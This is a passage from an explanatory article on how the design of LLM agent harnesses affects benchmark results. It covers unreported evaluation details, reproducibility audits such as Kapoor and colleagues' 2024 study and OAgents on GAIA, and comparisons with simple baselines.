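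Testing is often even harder outside coding. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, trials with users and monitoring. If an AI agent handles insurance, for example, its mistakes may show up only months later as financial losses or delays in patients' treatment. Ronacher also calls testing the hardest problem in building agents.

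Noise can even hide ordinary bugs. In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, and the model seemed forgetful. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of tests. Users complained, but at first the company could not easily tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

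### Companies compete, and tasks differ

Harnesses are also products. Liu and Han note that Zhipu AI advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code with the same model in both harnesses. A company with such an advantage has little reason to help competitors match it. Some harnesses are also closed source. Ben Sghaier and colleagues had to leave Claude Code out of their study because its public repository contains problem reports but not the full source code.

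But secrecy is probably a minor cause, because Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode are all open source and still differ in many ways. More importantly, outsiders can see from open code what developers chose, but not how well the alternatives did in their tests. For example, outsiders only know that the 25-word limit hurt Claude Code because Anthropic published an account of it after users complained.

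Different tasks also need different designs. The agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed worked in 26 fields. Two of the interviewed teams run voice agents that must reply at the speed of conversation, while others process requests overnight. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing the medical need and then identifying risks, always in that order. Letting it choose its own steps, as Codex does, would add risk without much benefit, and 16 of the 20 teams used fixed workflows of this kind. One harness may not suit every task even within a single mixed benchmark. *HarnessX*, a 2026 study of automatic harness improvement, reports no gain on GAIA with GPT-5.4 until the system could keep separate variants for different kinds of tasks.

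But the variety of tasks cannot explain why Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode differ so much, since all three do roughly the same job.

### How conventions settled in other software

Developers of traditional software have agreed on a great deal, though it often took them a long time. For example, a 1978 book by Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie served as the informal definition of the programming language C, and compilers came to handle some programs differently. The American National Standards Institute set up a committee in 1983 to standardize the language, and the committee completed the standard in 1989.

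Operating systems followed a similar path. In 1988 the engineering association IEEE published POSIX, a standard for how programs request files and other services from Unix-like systems. Anthropic's engineers use one of these requests, `read()`, as their model of a lasting interface because it works the same way on a disk from the 1970s and on a modern drive.

Programmers settled on Git for version control without a formal standard. When Linus Torvalds released it in 2005, they used several competing systems. Git was fast and free, and the website GitHub, which opened in 2008, made it the easiest way to share code. Within about a decade, Git had become the usual choice.

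Several conditions helped conventions for C, POSIX and Git take hold. The underlying platforms were stable enough for a convention to remain useful for years. Tests were repeatable, so two companies could run the same C program and agree on whether a compiler handled it correctly. Standards committees could settle disputes about C and POSIX, and in practice the dominant website could do so for Git. Agent developers have standards for interfaces, such as MCP, but they lack stable models and cheap, repeatable tests of behaviour. Yang and colleagues note that developers of traditional software usually track and limit changes, while prompts change often and with little version control.

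The contrast between agent development and traditional programming is easy to exaggerate. C had no formal standard for more than a decade after *The C Programming Language* was published in 1978, and LLM agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Traditional programmers, like agent developers, have also agreed more on interfaces than on design. They still disagree about whether to use languages that check types in advance and whether to build one large program or many small services, and teams that all use Git organise their work in it differently.

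The larger difference is how easily developers can compare results. Two databases with quite different designs can run the same queries on the same data, and anyone can repeat the test, so programmers who disagree about design can still find out which database is faster.

### The circle

The lack of common agent designs and the lack of fair comparisons reinforce each other. Suppose a team believes that a more forgiving editing tool makes its agent better at fixing code. A higher pass rate than its competitors' would not prove this, because their agents also have different prompts, search tools and stopping rules. The other teams then have no strong reason to adopt the tool, so they keep their own. The next team with a good idea has to compare its agent with others that still differ in all these ways.

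Benchmarks alone do not solve this, because somebody has to connect each agent to them. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found no clear standards for the scripts that evaluate agents and warned that this could let bugs in. The connecting code, called an adapter, can greatly affect the score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that without standard interfaces, prompt quirks and unreported engineering details could account for most of the apparent progress.

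The circle also helps explain why developers have settled on common interfaces first. A developer can see within minutes whether an MCP server connects to an agent. But finding out whether a planning step improves the agent may take hundreds of attempts, and the answer may hold for only one model.

### Do common designs matter?

Variety may be useful while the field is young. Many teams can try more ideas than a committee could, and an early standard might have preserved a mistake. For example, if developers had standardized on context resets in 2025, they would now have to revise the standard to remove them. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a hosted service for long tasks, partly reflects this reasoning. It has fixed interfaces for the session record, the harness and the place where commands run, but developers can change the harness itself.

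Separate searches for a good harness can also produce similar designs. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own harness, starting from a very small one. Three independent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol produced largely the same mechanisms. In the first round, all three added limits on tool output, time limits for commands and a way to shorten the history. These are also common in harnesses written by people, which suggests that some parts of a good design do not depend on who looks for it. But all three runs used the same model and starting point, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. With another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the rewritten harness did worse than the original.

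Exploration is useful only if developers can recognise the better designs and keep them. The 35 releases of Qwen Code were also a kind of exploration, but its developers did not test the agent regularly, so they had no reliable way to identify and keep the changes that helped.

A more radical reply is that better models will make most harness choices unimportant, and there is some evidence for this. *HarnessX* reports that stronger models gained less from improvements to the harness. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 44. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in all three harnesses on 391 SWE-bench Verified tasks. But a model that already solves most tasks has little room to improve, so these results may be due as much to easy benchmarks as to the harness no longer mattering.

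Other findings, however, suggest that the choice of harness matters. *CoEvoBench* (2026) compares gains from training a model with gains from changing its harness. Training brought over 80% of the gain on a test of tool calls, but the harness brought most of it on the other four tasks. Changing either one also altered how much the other helped. These results come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Harnesses can also differ in cost even when their pass rates do not. Liu and Han found that for one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

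Better models also make new designs possible. Anthropic's engineers originally ran each agent in a single container, an isolated environment for running code, because earlier models could not manage several containers at once. Newer models could, so the single container became the limitation and the engineers had to redesign the system.

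## What does a published description of an agent leave out?

Papers often summarise an agent design in a sentence such as "the agent reasons, acts and reflects on failures". This leaves out the implementation details, so two people can follow the description faithfully and still build agents that get different scores.

### Nine decisions behind one sentence

Anyone who builds this agent has to settle at least the following:

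- Prompt text: which words ask the model to reason and reflect, and whether the prompt includes examples.
- Tool definitions: which tools exist, and what their names, arguments and descriptions are.
- Parsing: what the harness does with a reply that is almost, but not quite, in the required format.
- Error messages: what the model sees when a tool fails.
- Truncation: how much of a long output the model sees, and which part.
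- Retries: which failures lead to another try, and whether the harness repeats one request or the whole attempt.
- Step limit: how many steps the model has before the harness ends the attempt.
- Sampling settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and similar settings.
- Final answer: how the harness finds the answer in the model's last message, and what it submits if there is none.

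Any one of these decisions can change a result. One parser in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) accepted a reply only if all of it was valid JSON, a common format for structured data. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose first, and the parser rejected 309 of its replies. A looser parser, which ignores any text before the first brace and after the last, would have accepted 308 of them. The rejections forced the study to exclude all 50 of the model's simulated worlds. It had excluded none in an earlier phase, which used the looser parser and the original prompts.

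Retries need many rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists at least 15 kinds of failure, each with its own response. For example, that harness never retries after a login error, but when the conversation is too long, it summarises the history and resends the request up to three times. These rules keep an attempt going, whereas restarting the whole attempt gives the agent a fresh chance at the task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a harness that restarted an attempt up to five times after any error and kept only the last result. The study also found that when a tool failed, the model received an empty object instead of the error message. This did not affect the study's measurements, but a model that is supposed to reflect on its failures can learn little from that.

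Even the calculation of a pass rate can vary. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares how four programs for the same benchmark treat a test that runs out of time. The official program counts the task as failed, verifiers may retry it and count it as solved, and SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent leave it out of the total. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves 50, and the tests for another ten run out of time. Its pass rate would be 50% under the official rule, up to 60% with retries, and 55.6% (50 out of 90) with the ten tasks left out. None of the four programs reports which rule it applied.

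### Two agents from the same description

Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, each build an agent that reasons, acts and reflects on failures. They use the same model and try their agents on the bug in the online shop's `final_price` function. Both times, the model repairs the faulty line but misspells a variable in the next line, so one of the shop's tests fails. The test program prints 300 lines of output, with the passing tests first and the failure at the end.

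| Decision | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Effect on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Ignores text around the JSON | Accepts only pure JSON | The model's first reply starts with a sentence, so Ben's agent loses a step |
| Truncation | Shows the last 100 lines | Shows the first 100 lines | Only Ana's agent shows the model the failed test |
| Meaning of "failure" | Any command that ends with an error | An attempt that ends without an answer | Only Ana's agent asks the model to reflect |

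Ana's agent corrects the spelling and solves the task. In Ben's agent, the model sees 100 lines of passing tests and finishes, so the misspelling stays in the code. Ben had reasons for his choices. A strict parser keeps the harness from running a command that the model only quoted as an example, and the first lines of output are often the most useful because one early error can cause many later ones. A paper about either agent could use the same one-sentence description.

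Real harnesses differ in similar ways. For *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI models wrote harnesses in which other models then worked. When a reply hit its length limit in the middle of a tool request, one harness did not run the broken request but put its invalid text back into the conversation. Another, written by GPT-6.1 Sol, dropped such requests and doubled the length limit after each cut-off reply, up to 20,000 tokens. In one attempt, a GLM model then produced five replies that reached the maximum length and contained only reasoning. The harness ended the attempt after six turns without a tool request, one hour into a four-hour budget, before the agent had put its program in the file that would be graded.

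### What OAgents found on GAIA

In *OAgents*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how much such choices matter on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and tool use. They found published results very hard to reproduce, even with public code, because there was no standard for the details of tools and prompts, the number of runs, the handling of errors, or the way teams combined several results into one. Technical reports generally do not mention these factors, and public code often omits them too, even though they sometimes have a larger effect than a new design.

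Published descriptions of agents sometimes leave out how many attempts went into a score. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three does. Some teams merged the results of several runs and still called the score pass@1.

Zhu and colleagues reran two published systems. Open Deep Research had a reported score of 55.15% but scored 49.70% in the rerun. These scores correspond to 91 and 82 correct answers on GAIA's public set of 165 questions. OWL, in which several models play different roles, had a score of 58.18%, which Zhu and colleagues list as pass@3. Their own version scored 53.33% with one attempt per question. They also list a third system, AWorld, with 61.81% for pass@1 and 77.58% under an unknown measure.

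The different measures explain at least part of OWL's gap, but the cause of the drop for Open Deep Research is unclear. The team reports considerable variation between runs but gives no figures, so chance may have contributed. It is also unclear which software the team reran, because the article cites a LangChain project for Open Deep Research but the results table lists the rerun under smolagents, a Hugging Face library.

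The protocol that Zhu and colleagues propose requires an exact match with the correct answer and normally reports average pass@1. An agent may answer again if its answer is empty or contains "Unable to determine", but not if it is wrong. This rule favours agents that report that they cannot determine the answer over agents that guess wrongly. Zhu and colleagues also recommend tuning the sampling settings and using majority votes to make results more stable. The protocol does not limit the number of retries or specify how many runs go into the average.

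The researchers used this protocol to build a modular agent, also called OAgents, and compare different versions of its components. The last column of the table converts the scores to numbers of questions, assuming the 165-question set.

| Change | Before | After | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different tool for reading web pages | 44.20% | 51.52% | 12 |
| Five search sources instead of one | 51.52% | 55.15% | 6 |
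| Rewriting search queries | 55.15% | 58.18% | 5 |
| Revising the plan instead of following a fixed workflow | 47.88% | 51.52% | 6 |
| Splitting the task into subtasks | 51.52% | 53.94% | 4 |
| Adding planning tips to the prompt | 51.52% | 66.06% | 24 |
| Summarising each step for memory | 51.52% | 52.12% | 1 |
| Summaries, retrieval and long-term memory together | 51.52% | 55.76% | 7 |

In *OAgents*, the planning tips, which are advice drawn from logs of earlier errors, helped most. The paper does not specify which tasks produced those logs. If they were GAIA questions, some of the gain may come from preparing for that test. The paper also omits the tips themselves, printing the planning prompt with a placeholder where they belong.

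A new set of tools also raised accuracy from 48.15% to 74.07% on 27 questions with images, audio or other files. Reflection raised the overall score by 3.03 points but lowered the score on the hardest questions by 6.62. Choosing the best of four samples raised the overall score by 5.19 points. The improved search and file tools together helped every model, adding from 4.24 points with OpenAI's o1 to 20.61 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

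The evidence is weaker for the claim in the article's abstract that some components are redundant. Step summaries added only one correct answer, as did going from one search source to three. The team also removed browser actions such as clicking and scrolling, leaving only search, visit and read. They report that this simpler agent remained competitive but give no separate score for the change.

The headline result of *OAgents* has the same weakness that the paper criticises. The agent scored 66.67% with pass@1 and 73.93% with pass@3. *OAgents* presents the pass@3 score as the best of all the systems it lists, but its table doesn't give the number of attempts for most of the others. The agent would rank fifth with its pass@1 score.

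### An audit from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues had found similar problems a year earlier in papers that tested agents on HumanEval and WebArena. They identified five causes.

An evaluation script may assume a design that some agents do not follow. Developers of those agents then have to write their own scripts, and their results may not be comparable.

Developers reuse benchmarks made for plain language models to evaluate agents. Three of HumanEval's 164 problems have no example tests. A plain model can still attempt them, but agents such as Reflexion, LATS and LDB run the example tests to decide whether to revise their code. Reflexion's developers removed the three problems. LATS's developers removed the same three, plus a fourth because of an execution error, and LDB's developers wrote the missing tests. Neither the Reflexion paper nor the LATS paper mentioned the removals. Leaderboard websites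 such as PapersWithCode listed results for agents and plain models together, despite differences in the evaluation methods.

Researchers rarely repeat agent runs or report error ranges, because testing agents is expensive. SWE-agent had a limit of $4 per task, so one run on the full SWE-bench, which has over 2,000 tasks, could cost over $8,000.

**Agents depend on their surroundings.** WebArena's imitation of Reddit limits how often a user can post. If an agent does the posting tasks one after another, later ones are more likely to fail, so the result depends on task order. The limit affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in the evaluation of STeP, a web agent, but only two in WebArena's own evaluation.

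**The lack of standards allows bugs in agent evaluations.** The evaluation of LATS ran only part of the tests for some HumanEval problems and accepted some incorrect programs, which added about 3 points to its score. One of STeP's logs recorded a post as successful although the posting limit had blocked it. STeP's developers also dropped eight tasks for unclear reasons.

Kapoor and colleagues ran each HumanEval agent five times on all 164 problems. The table shows some of the results.

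| System | Reported | Mean of five runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| LDB with Reflexion and GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
| GPT-4 alone, as reported in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

The largest gap is in the last row, for a model with no agent design around it. A baseline that is 14.6 points too low makes every agent in the same paper look better than it is. The LDB paper also credited GPT-3.5 with the programs that LDB started from, but GPT-4 had written them. Its authors acknowledged the mistake.

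Kapoor and colleagues blame many of these discrepancies on poor standards more than on individual mistakes, and hold benchmark developers mainly responsible. The scores are now outdated, but a year later Zhu and colleagues still found unreported retries and unclear numbers of attempts on a different benchmark.

### Later attempts to reproduce published results

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. The papers used language models for many purposes and were not specifically about agents. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to provide complete code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The researchers repeated the experiments up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. They reproduced two studies in part and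 none in full.

One of the other three papers tested how well models translate programs into other programming languages, and reported that 79.9% of translations from Python were successful. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test 15 times and estimated a range of 45.6% to 55.3%. They had to choose a version of GPT-4 because the original paper didn't specify one. The original paper doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the difference comes from the version or from something else.

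Many of the missing details are listed at the start of this section. Of the 85 papers, 50 gave their prompts or prompt templates, 29 gave the temperature, and 14 gave other sampling settings. Only 22 described how they handled limits on context length, and eight did not name the model. An agent paper has more to report, including tools, error messages and stopping rules.

Official checks of the code did not solve the problem. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives some papers a badge for reusable code and data. Half of the papers with this badge did not meet its requirements about a year later. Angermeir and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had missed problems or the code and data had deteriorated since.

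In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested seven agent frameworks with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They named differences between published frameworks and their released code as a threat to the validity of their results. For example, the official example code for Trae, a coding agent from ByteDance, did not fully include some components of its published design. Yin and colleagues used the released version, so their scores describe software that a user can download, but not necessarily the published design.

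A detail can also largely determine a result even when the code is complete. On 300 program repair tasks, AgentOrchestra solved 3%, GPTswarm 5% and OWL 10%, while the other four frameworks solved 49% to 54% at their best. Yin and colleagues explain that the three weakest had no tool for writing changes in the format the benchmark required. AgentOrchestra and OWL both use a planner that directs other agents, but it is hard to tell from these scores whether such a planner helps, because a correct repair in the wrong format would still have failed.

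### When the paper and the code disagree

*SciCoQA* (2026) is a benchmark for finding three kinds of mismatch between papers and code. The code may do something different from what the paper describes, the paper may leave out an important part of the code, or the code may lack a step that the paper describes, as with Trae. The benchmark excludes ordinary bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper.

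A paper can differ from its code without any intention to mislead. One person may write the code and another the paper, the paper may simplify the method to make it readable, or a late change to the code may never reach the text. *Position* (2026), an essay on how to verify machine learning research, adds that page limits leave some details only in the code. Public code can also omit steps that the paper's results depend on, such as ensembling, which combines several predictions to raise a score.

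Nobody knows how often mismatches between a paper and its code affect results. *ReproBridge* (2026) used AI agents to help identify 238 contradictions between machine learning papers and their code. One paper gave a learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) of 0.0001, but its code used 0.001. People did not validate the findings, and the analysis did not measure how much the contradictions changed the results.

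Public code appears to make results easier to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of machine learning papers. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded for 41% of papers with public code, data and trained models, 27% of papers without the trained models, and 12% of papers without code. The three groups contain different papers, so the availability of code may not explain the whole difference.

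### Why public code does not identify the cause of a gain

Public code lets readers look up the parser, the line limits and often the exact prompts, but the model behind a result may no longer be available. At least four of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce used models that OpenAI had withdrawn. More importantly, code shows only the combination of choices that its developers made. Finding out which choice produced a gain requires running the agent with other choices.

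Suppose Ana and Ben publish their code, and a reader finds the three differences in the table above. If Ben's agent had shown the last 100 lines, the output would have included the failed test, and the model could have corrected the spelling without reflection. If the agent had instead treated every failed command as a failure, it would have prompted the model to reflect, and the model could have run the tests again to find the problem. Either change would probably have been enough, so Ana's success does not depend on just her truncation rule or just her definition of failure.

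Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three decisions with two options each give eight possible agents, and nine such decisions give 512. Running all 512 once on 50 tasks would take 25,600 attempts. Changing one decision at a time takes far fewer attempts but can be misleading. Ana's agent would probably still solve the task if she changed only the truncation rule or only the definition of failure. She might conclude that neither matters, although changing both would make the agent fail.

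## When a new agent design scores higher, is its main idea the reason?

Suppose a team adds self-review to the online shop's coding agent, and the share of bugs it fixes rises from 50% to 60%. Self-review may be the reason, but there are three other possible explanations.

The new agent may score higher only because it makes more model calls. Self-review gives the model a second chance at each bug, and a second attempt without any review might help just as much. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success and the shop's tests could recognise a correct fix, two plain attempts would fix 75% of the bugs. To rule this out, the team has to compare the agents on an equal budget of tokens or money.

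The team may also have tuned the new agent more carefully, for example by rewriting its prompts for weeks while leaving the old agent unchanged. To control for this, the team can give the old agent the same amount of tuning on the same practice tasks.

The gain may instead come from engineering improvements unrelated to the idea. A programmer who adds the review step might also fix a parser or extend a time limit. An ablation, which removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest unchanged, can test this. The team would remove the review step, keep the other changes, and see how much of the gain remains.

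Researchers had a similar problem in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran different programmers' code for the same algorithm and got markedly different results. An algorithm could therefore look better than another because of details in its code.

### Simple baselines on HumanEval

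In their 2024 audit, Kapoor and colleagues also compared LDB, Reflexion and LATS with much simpler agents on HumanEval. When code fails an example test, LDB has a model debug it, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores several alternative solutions.

The researchers wrote three baselines that also run the example tests but contain none of these ideas:

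- Retry calls the same model again until the code passes, with at most five attempts.
- Warming does the same but makes the model's output more random as it goes. The temperature is 0 for the first attempt, 0.3 for the next two and 0.5 for the last two.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

The baselines and the published designs were each run five times. The table compares the two groups and includes the average cost per run.

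| System | Mean accuracy | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
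| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |

No design was significantly more accurate than warming. LDB led by 0.1 points, which is less than one problem. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems, and Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. Warming cost only 27% more than asking GPT-4 once, because it makes another call only when the code fails an example test. Kapoor and colleagues write that LDB costs over 50% more than warming, but the version of LDB in which GPT-4 writes the code and GPT-3.5 debugs it cost slightly less than warming.

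The GPT-4 version in this experiment was new at the time and might have been trained on HumanEval's problems, so the researchers repeated the comparison with models from June 2023. LDB with GPT-4 scored 91.2% and warming scored 90.6%, while LATS scored 83.5% and cost $360.

These results are mainly evidence about the earlier papers. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its own design with any of the three baselines on HumanEval, so extra attempts alone could have produced the published gains. To show how far extra attempts can raise a score, they cite AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The experiment does not show that debugging and reflection are useless. Kapoor and colleagues leave that question open and say such ideas may help on harder tasks, such as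 those in SWE-bench.

### The Pareto frontier

Ranking by accuracy alone would put LDB with GPT-4 first without showing its cost. Kapoor and colleagues instead plot accuracy against cost and draw the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. The five agents below are invented.

| Agent | Cost per task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | $1 | 40% |
| Q | $2 | 55% |
| R | $3 | 50% |
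| S | $4 | 57% |
| T | $5 | 60% |

R is not on the frontier, because Q costs less and solves more. No single agent beats S on both measures, but a user could send a random third of the tasks to Q and the rest to T. This mixture would also cost $4 per task on average and would solve 58.3%. Kapoor and colleagues count such mixtures, so their frontier would contain only P, Q and T.

By the same reasoning, GPT-4 alone is not on the frontier on HumanEval. It solves 89.6% of the problems for $1.93, while sending about a quarter of them to escalation and the rest to warming would solve about 91.2% at the same cost. A new design is more convincing if it lies beyond the frontier formed by simple baselines, because extra calls alone would then not explain its score.

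### Do the extra components help on harder tasks?

GAIA's questions are much harder than HumanEval's problems. In *Efficient Agents*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a default agent that used GPT-4.1 and changed one component at a time. The table converts their percentages into correct answers out of 165.

| Change to the default agent | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
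| None | 88 | 243,000 |
| Choose each action from four candidates | 89 | 325,000 |
| Revise the plan every two steps, not every step | 95 | 272,000 |
| Add summaries and a long-term note to the history | 90 | 259,000 |
| Replace the history with summaries | 85 | 367,000 |
| Keep only actions and observations in the history | 93 | 194,000 |
| Search five sources instead of two | 98 | 225,000 |
| Allow four steps instead of 12 | 69 | 88,000 |

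The most elaborate memory design added two correct answers, while choosing among four candidates added one and used a third more tokens. Adding search sources raised the score most and also reduced token use. *OAgents* had also found that extra sources helped. Better tools therefore raised the score more than the more ambitious ideas did, although differences of a few questions could be chance. The token counts are a more reliable guide to cost than the prices, because the article lists the same default agent at $0.52 in one table and $0.71 in another.

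Coding tasks with long histories are closer to what Kapoor and colleagues had in mind. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written summaries of the history with observation masking, a much simpler method that replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeps everything the model wrote. Both were tested in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Each table cell gives the pass rate and the cost per task.

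| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

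Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five rows, and summaries never raised the pass rate by more than a percentage point over masking. Part of the extra cost came from writing the summaries, which reached 7.2% of the total for Qwen3-Coder. An equal-budget comparison has to include such model calls, as Wang and colleagues do in their tests of medical agents. Agents also tended to work longer with summaries, perhaps because a summary hides signs that an attempt is failing. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking.

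The last row is an exception to the article's general conclusion that shortening the history does not significantly reduce the pass rate. With thinking turned on, Gemini lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, and both losses were statistically significant.

### How unequal tuning can create a gain

Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried masking in OpenHands, on 50 tasks. In SWE-agent, masking had worked best when the model could see the full outputs of the last ten steps, but with the same setting in OpenHands, the pass rate dropped sharply. When the researchers let the model see the last 58 steps instead, masking again did about as well as summaries.

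They suspect the difference comes from how the two harnesses treat failed actions. SWE-agent deletes retries after syntax errors from the history, but OpenHands keeps them, so ten steps of its history contain less useful information. Someone who proposed summaries for OpenHands and copied the baseline's setting from SWE-agent would have reported a large gain. The ablation would have looked fair, because only the method of shortening the history differed.

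Another experiment by Kapoor and colleagues suggests how much tuning can add. They used HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require information from several Wikipedia pages, and measured how often an agent found all the right pages. With Llama-3-70B and a plain prompt, the agent succeeded on 44.8% of questions. Instructions on how to format search queries raised this to 52.7%, and adding worked examples that software had selected raised it to 62.2%. A team that added such examples only to its own agent could gain almost ten points without a new design idea.

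The same formatting instructions lowered GPT-3.5's score from 43.6% to 37.7%. Equal tuning therefore means making a similar effort to find settings that suit each agent, rather than giving every agent identical settings.

### When planning, tools and context management help

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, wrote a harness that let them change context management, planning and tools separately. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in 176 settings. The results are more favourable to the components than those on HumanEval, but each component helped only under certain conditions.

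Context management helped most when the model's context limit was small. Methods that shorten the history raised the average pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points with a limit of 128,000. Without shortening, an attempt ended as soon as its history exceeded the limit. This happened in 78.7% of attempts at the smaller limit and 8.7% at the larger one, which explains most of the gain.

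The more elaborate methods were no more accurate than the simple ones. One version stored the deleted tool outputs and gave the model a tool for retrieving them. Models never used this tool in 36 of the 64 settings that included it, and having it did not raise the pass rate. The cheapest method overall deleted old outputs first and wrote a summary only if the history was still too long. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, Lindenbauer and colleagues also found that combining masking with summaries was cheaper than using either alone.

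The effects of planning and tools depended on the model. In the table, "no planning" removes the written plan that the model must keep up to date, and "shell only" removes the special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | Full harness | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
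| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Planning nearly doubled the pass rate of the smallest model. Without a plan, half of its attempts ended within five steps, and 68.6% ended before it had edited a file. The two strongest models kept going without a plan. For them, planning slightly lowered the pass rate but cut costs by about 30%, mainly because they spent fewer steps checking finished work. A paper that tested planning only on Nemotron-3 30B could report a large gain in accuracy, while one that used the 550B version would find lower costs.

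Mistral scored 23 points higher with special tools on SWE-bench Verified, but 7 points higher with only a shell on Terminal-Bench. The smallest model often requested tools that had been removed, and 66% of its shell-only attempts on Terminal-Bench ended after such a request. Its low score therefore partly reflects habits from training, not only the usefulness of the missing tools. Besides removing tools, the ablation also changed the instructions and dropped the automatic check after each edit.

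Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once. Their larger effects are convincing, but differences of two or three points may not be.

*ContextPilot* (2026) also reports a gain from added components. It gave Qwen3.5-397B tools for planning, for moving material out of the context and for long-term memory. Accuracy on BrowseComp+, a test of difficult web research, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Planning contributed only about 2 of the 17.5 points. Most of the gain came from the context and memory tools, which fits the finding that context management helps when a task produces more text than the model can use well.

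### The same design in different frameworks

Engineering can also make a design look bad. In *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) built the same two-part agent in 22 frameworks, with one part answering a question and the other checking the answer. They used the same model, GPT-5.2, and the same prompts throughout. The questions came from three benchmarks covering mixed reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and school science (ARC).

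The article reports that twelve frameworks had average scores between 74.6% and 75.9%, although its table contains thirteen in that range. These frameworks include some for single agents, some for teams of agents and some for workflows drawn as graphs. Most of the others had technical problems. Camel ran for 11 days on BBH without finishing, because it kept building histories that were too long and then cutting them up. AutoGen scored 90.9% on ARC but only 4.6% on GSM8K, where repeated exchanges between its agents used up the team's quota of model calls. A reader who saw only the GSM8K scores might conclude that teams of agents are bad at mathematics.

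The study is good evidence that a framework's label is a poor predictor of its accuracy. It is weaker evidence that agent designs do not matter, because all the frameworks ran the same design and would be expected to score similarly. All thirteen leading frameworks scored about 44% on GSM8K. The article attributes this to the model's weakness in arithmetic, but much older models solve most of these problems. A fault in the shared prompts, limits or scoring seems more likely, and it would have made the frameworks' average scores more similar.

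### One agent or several on an equal budget

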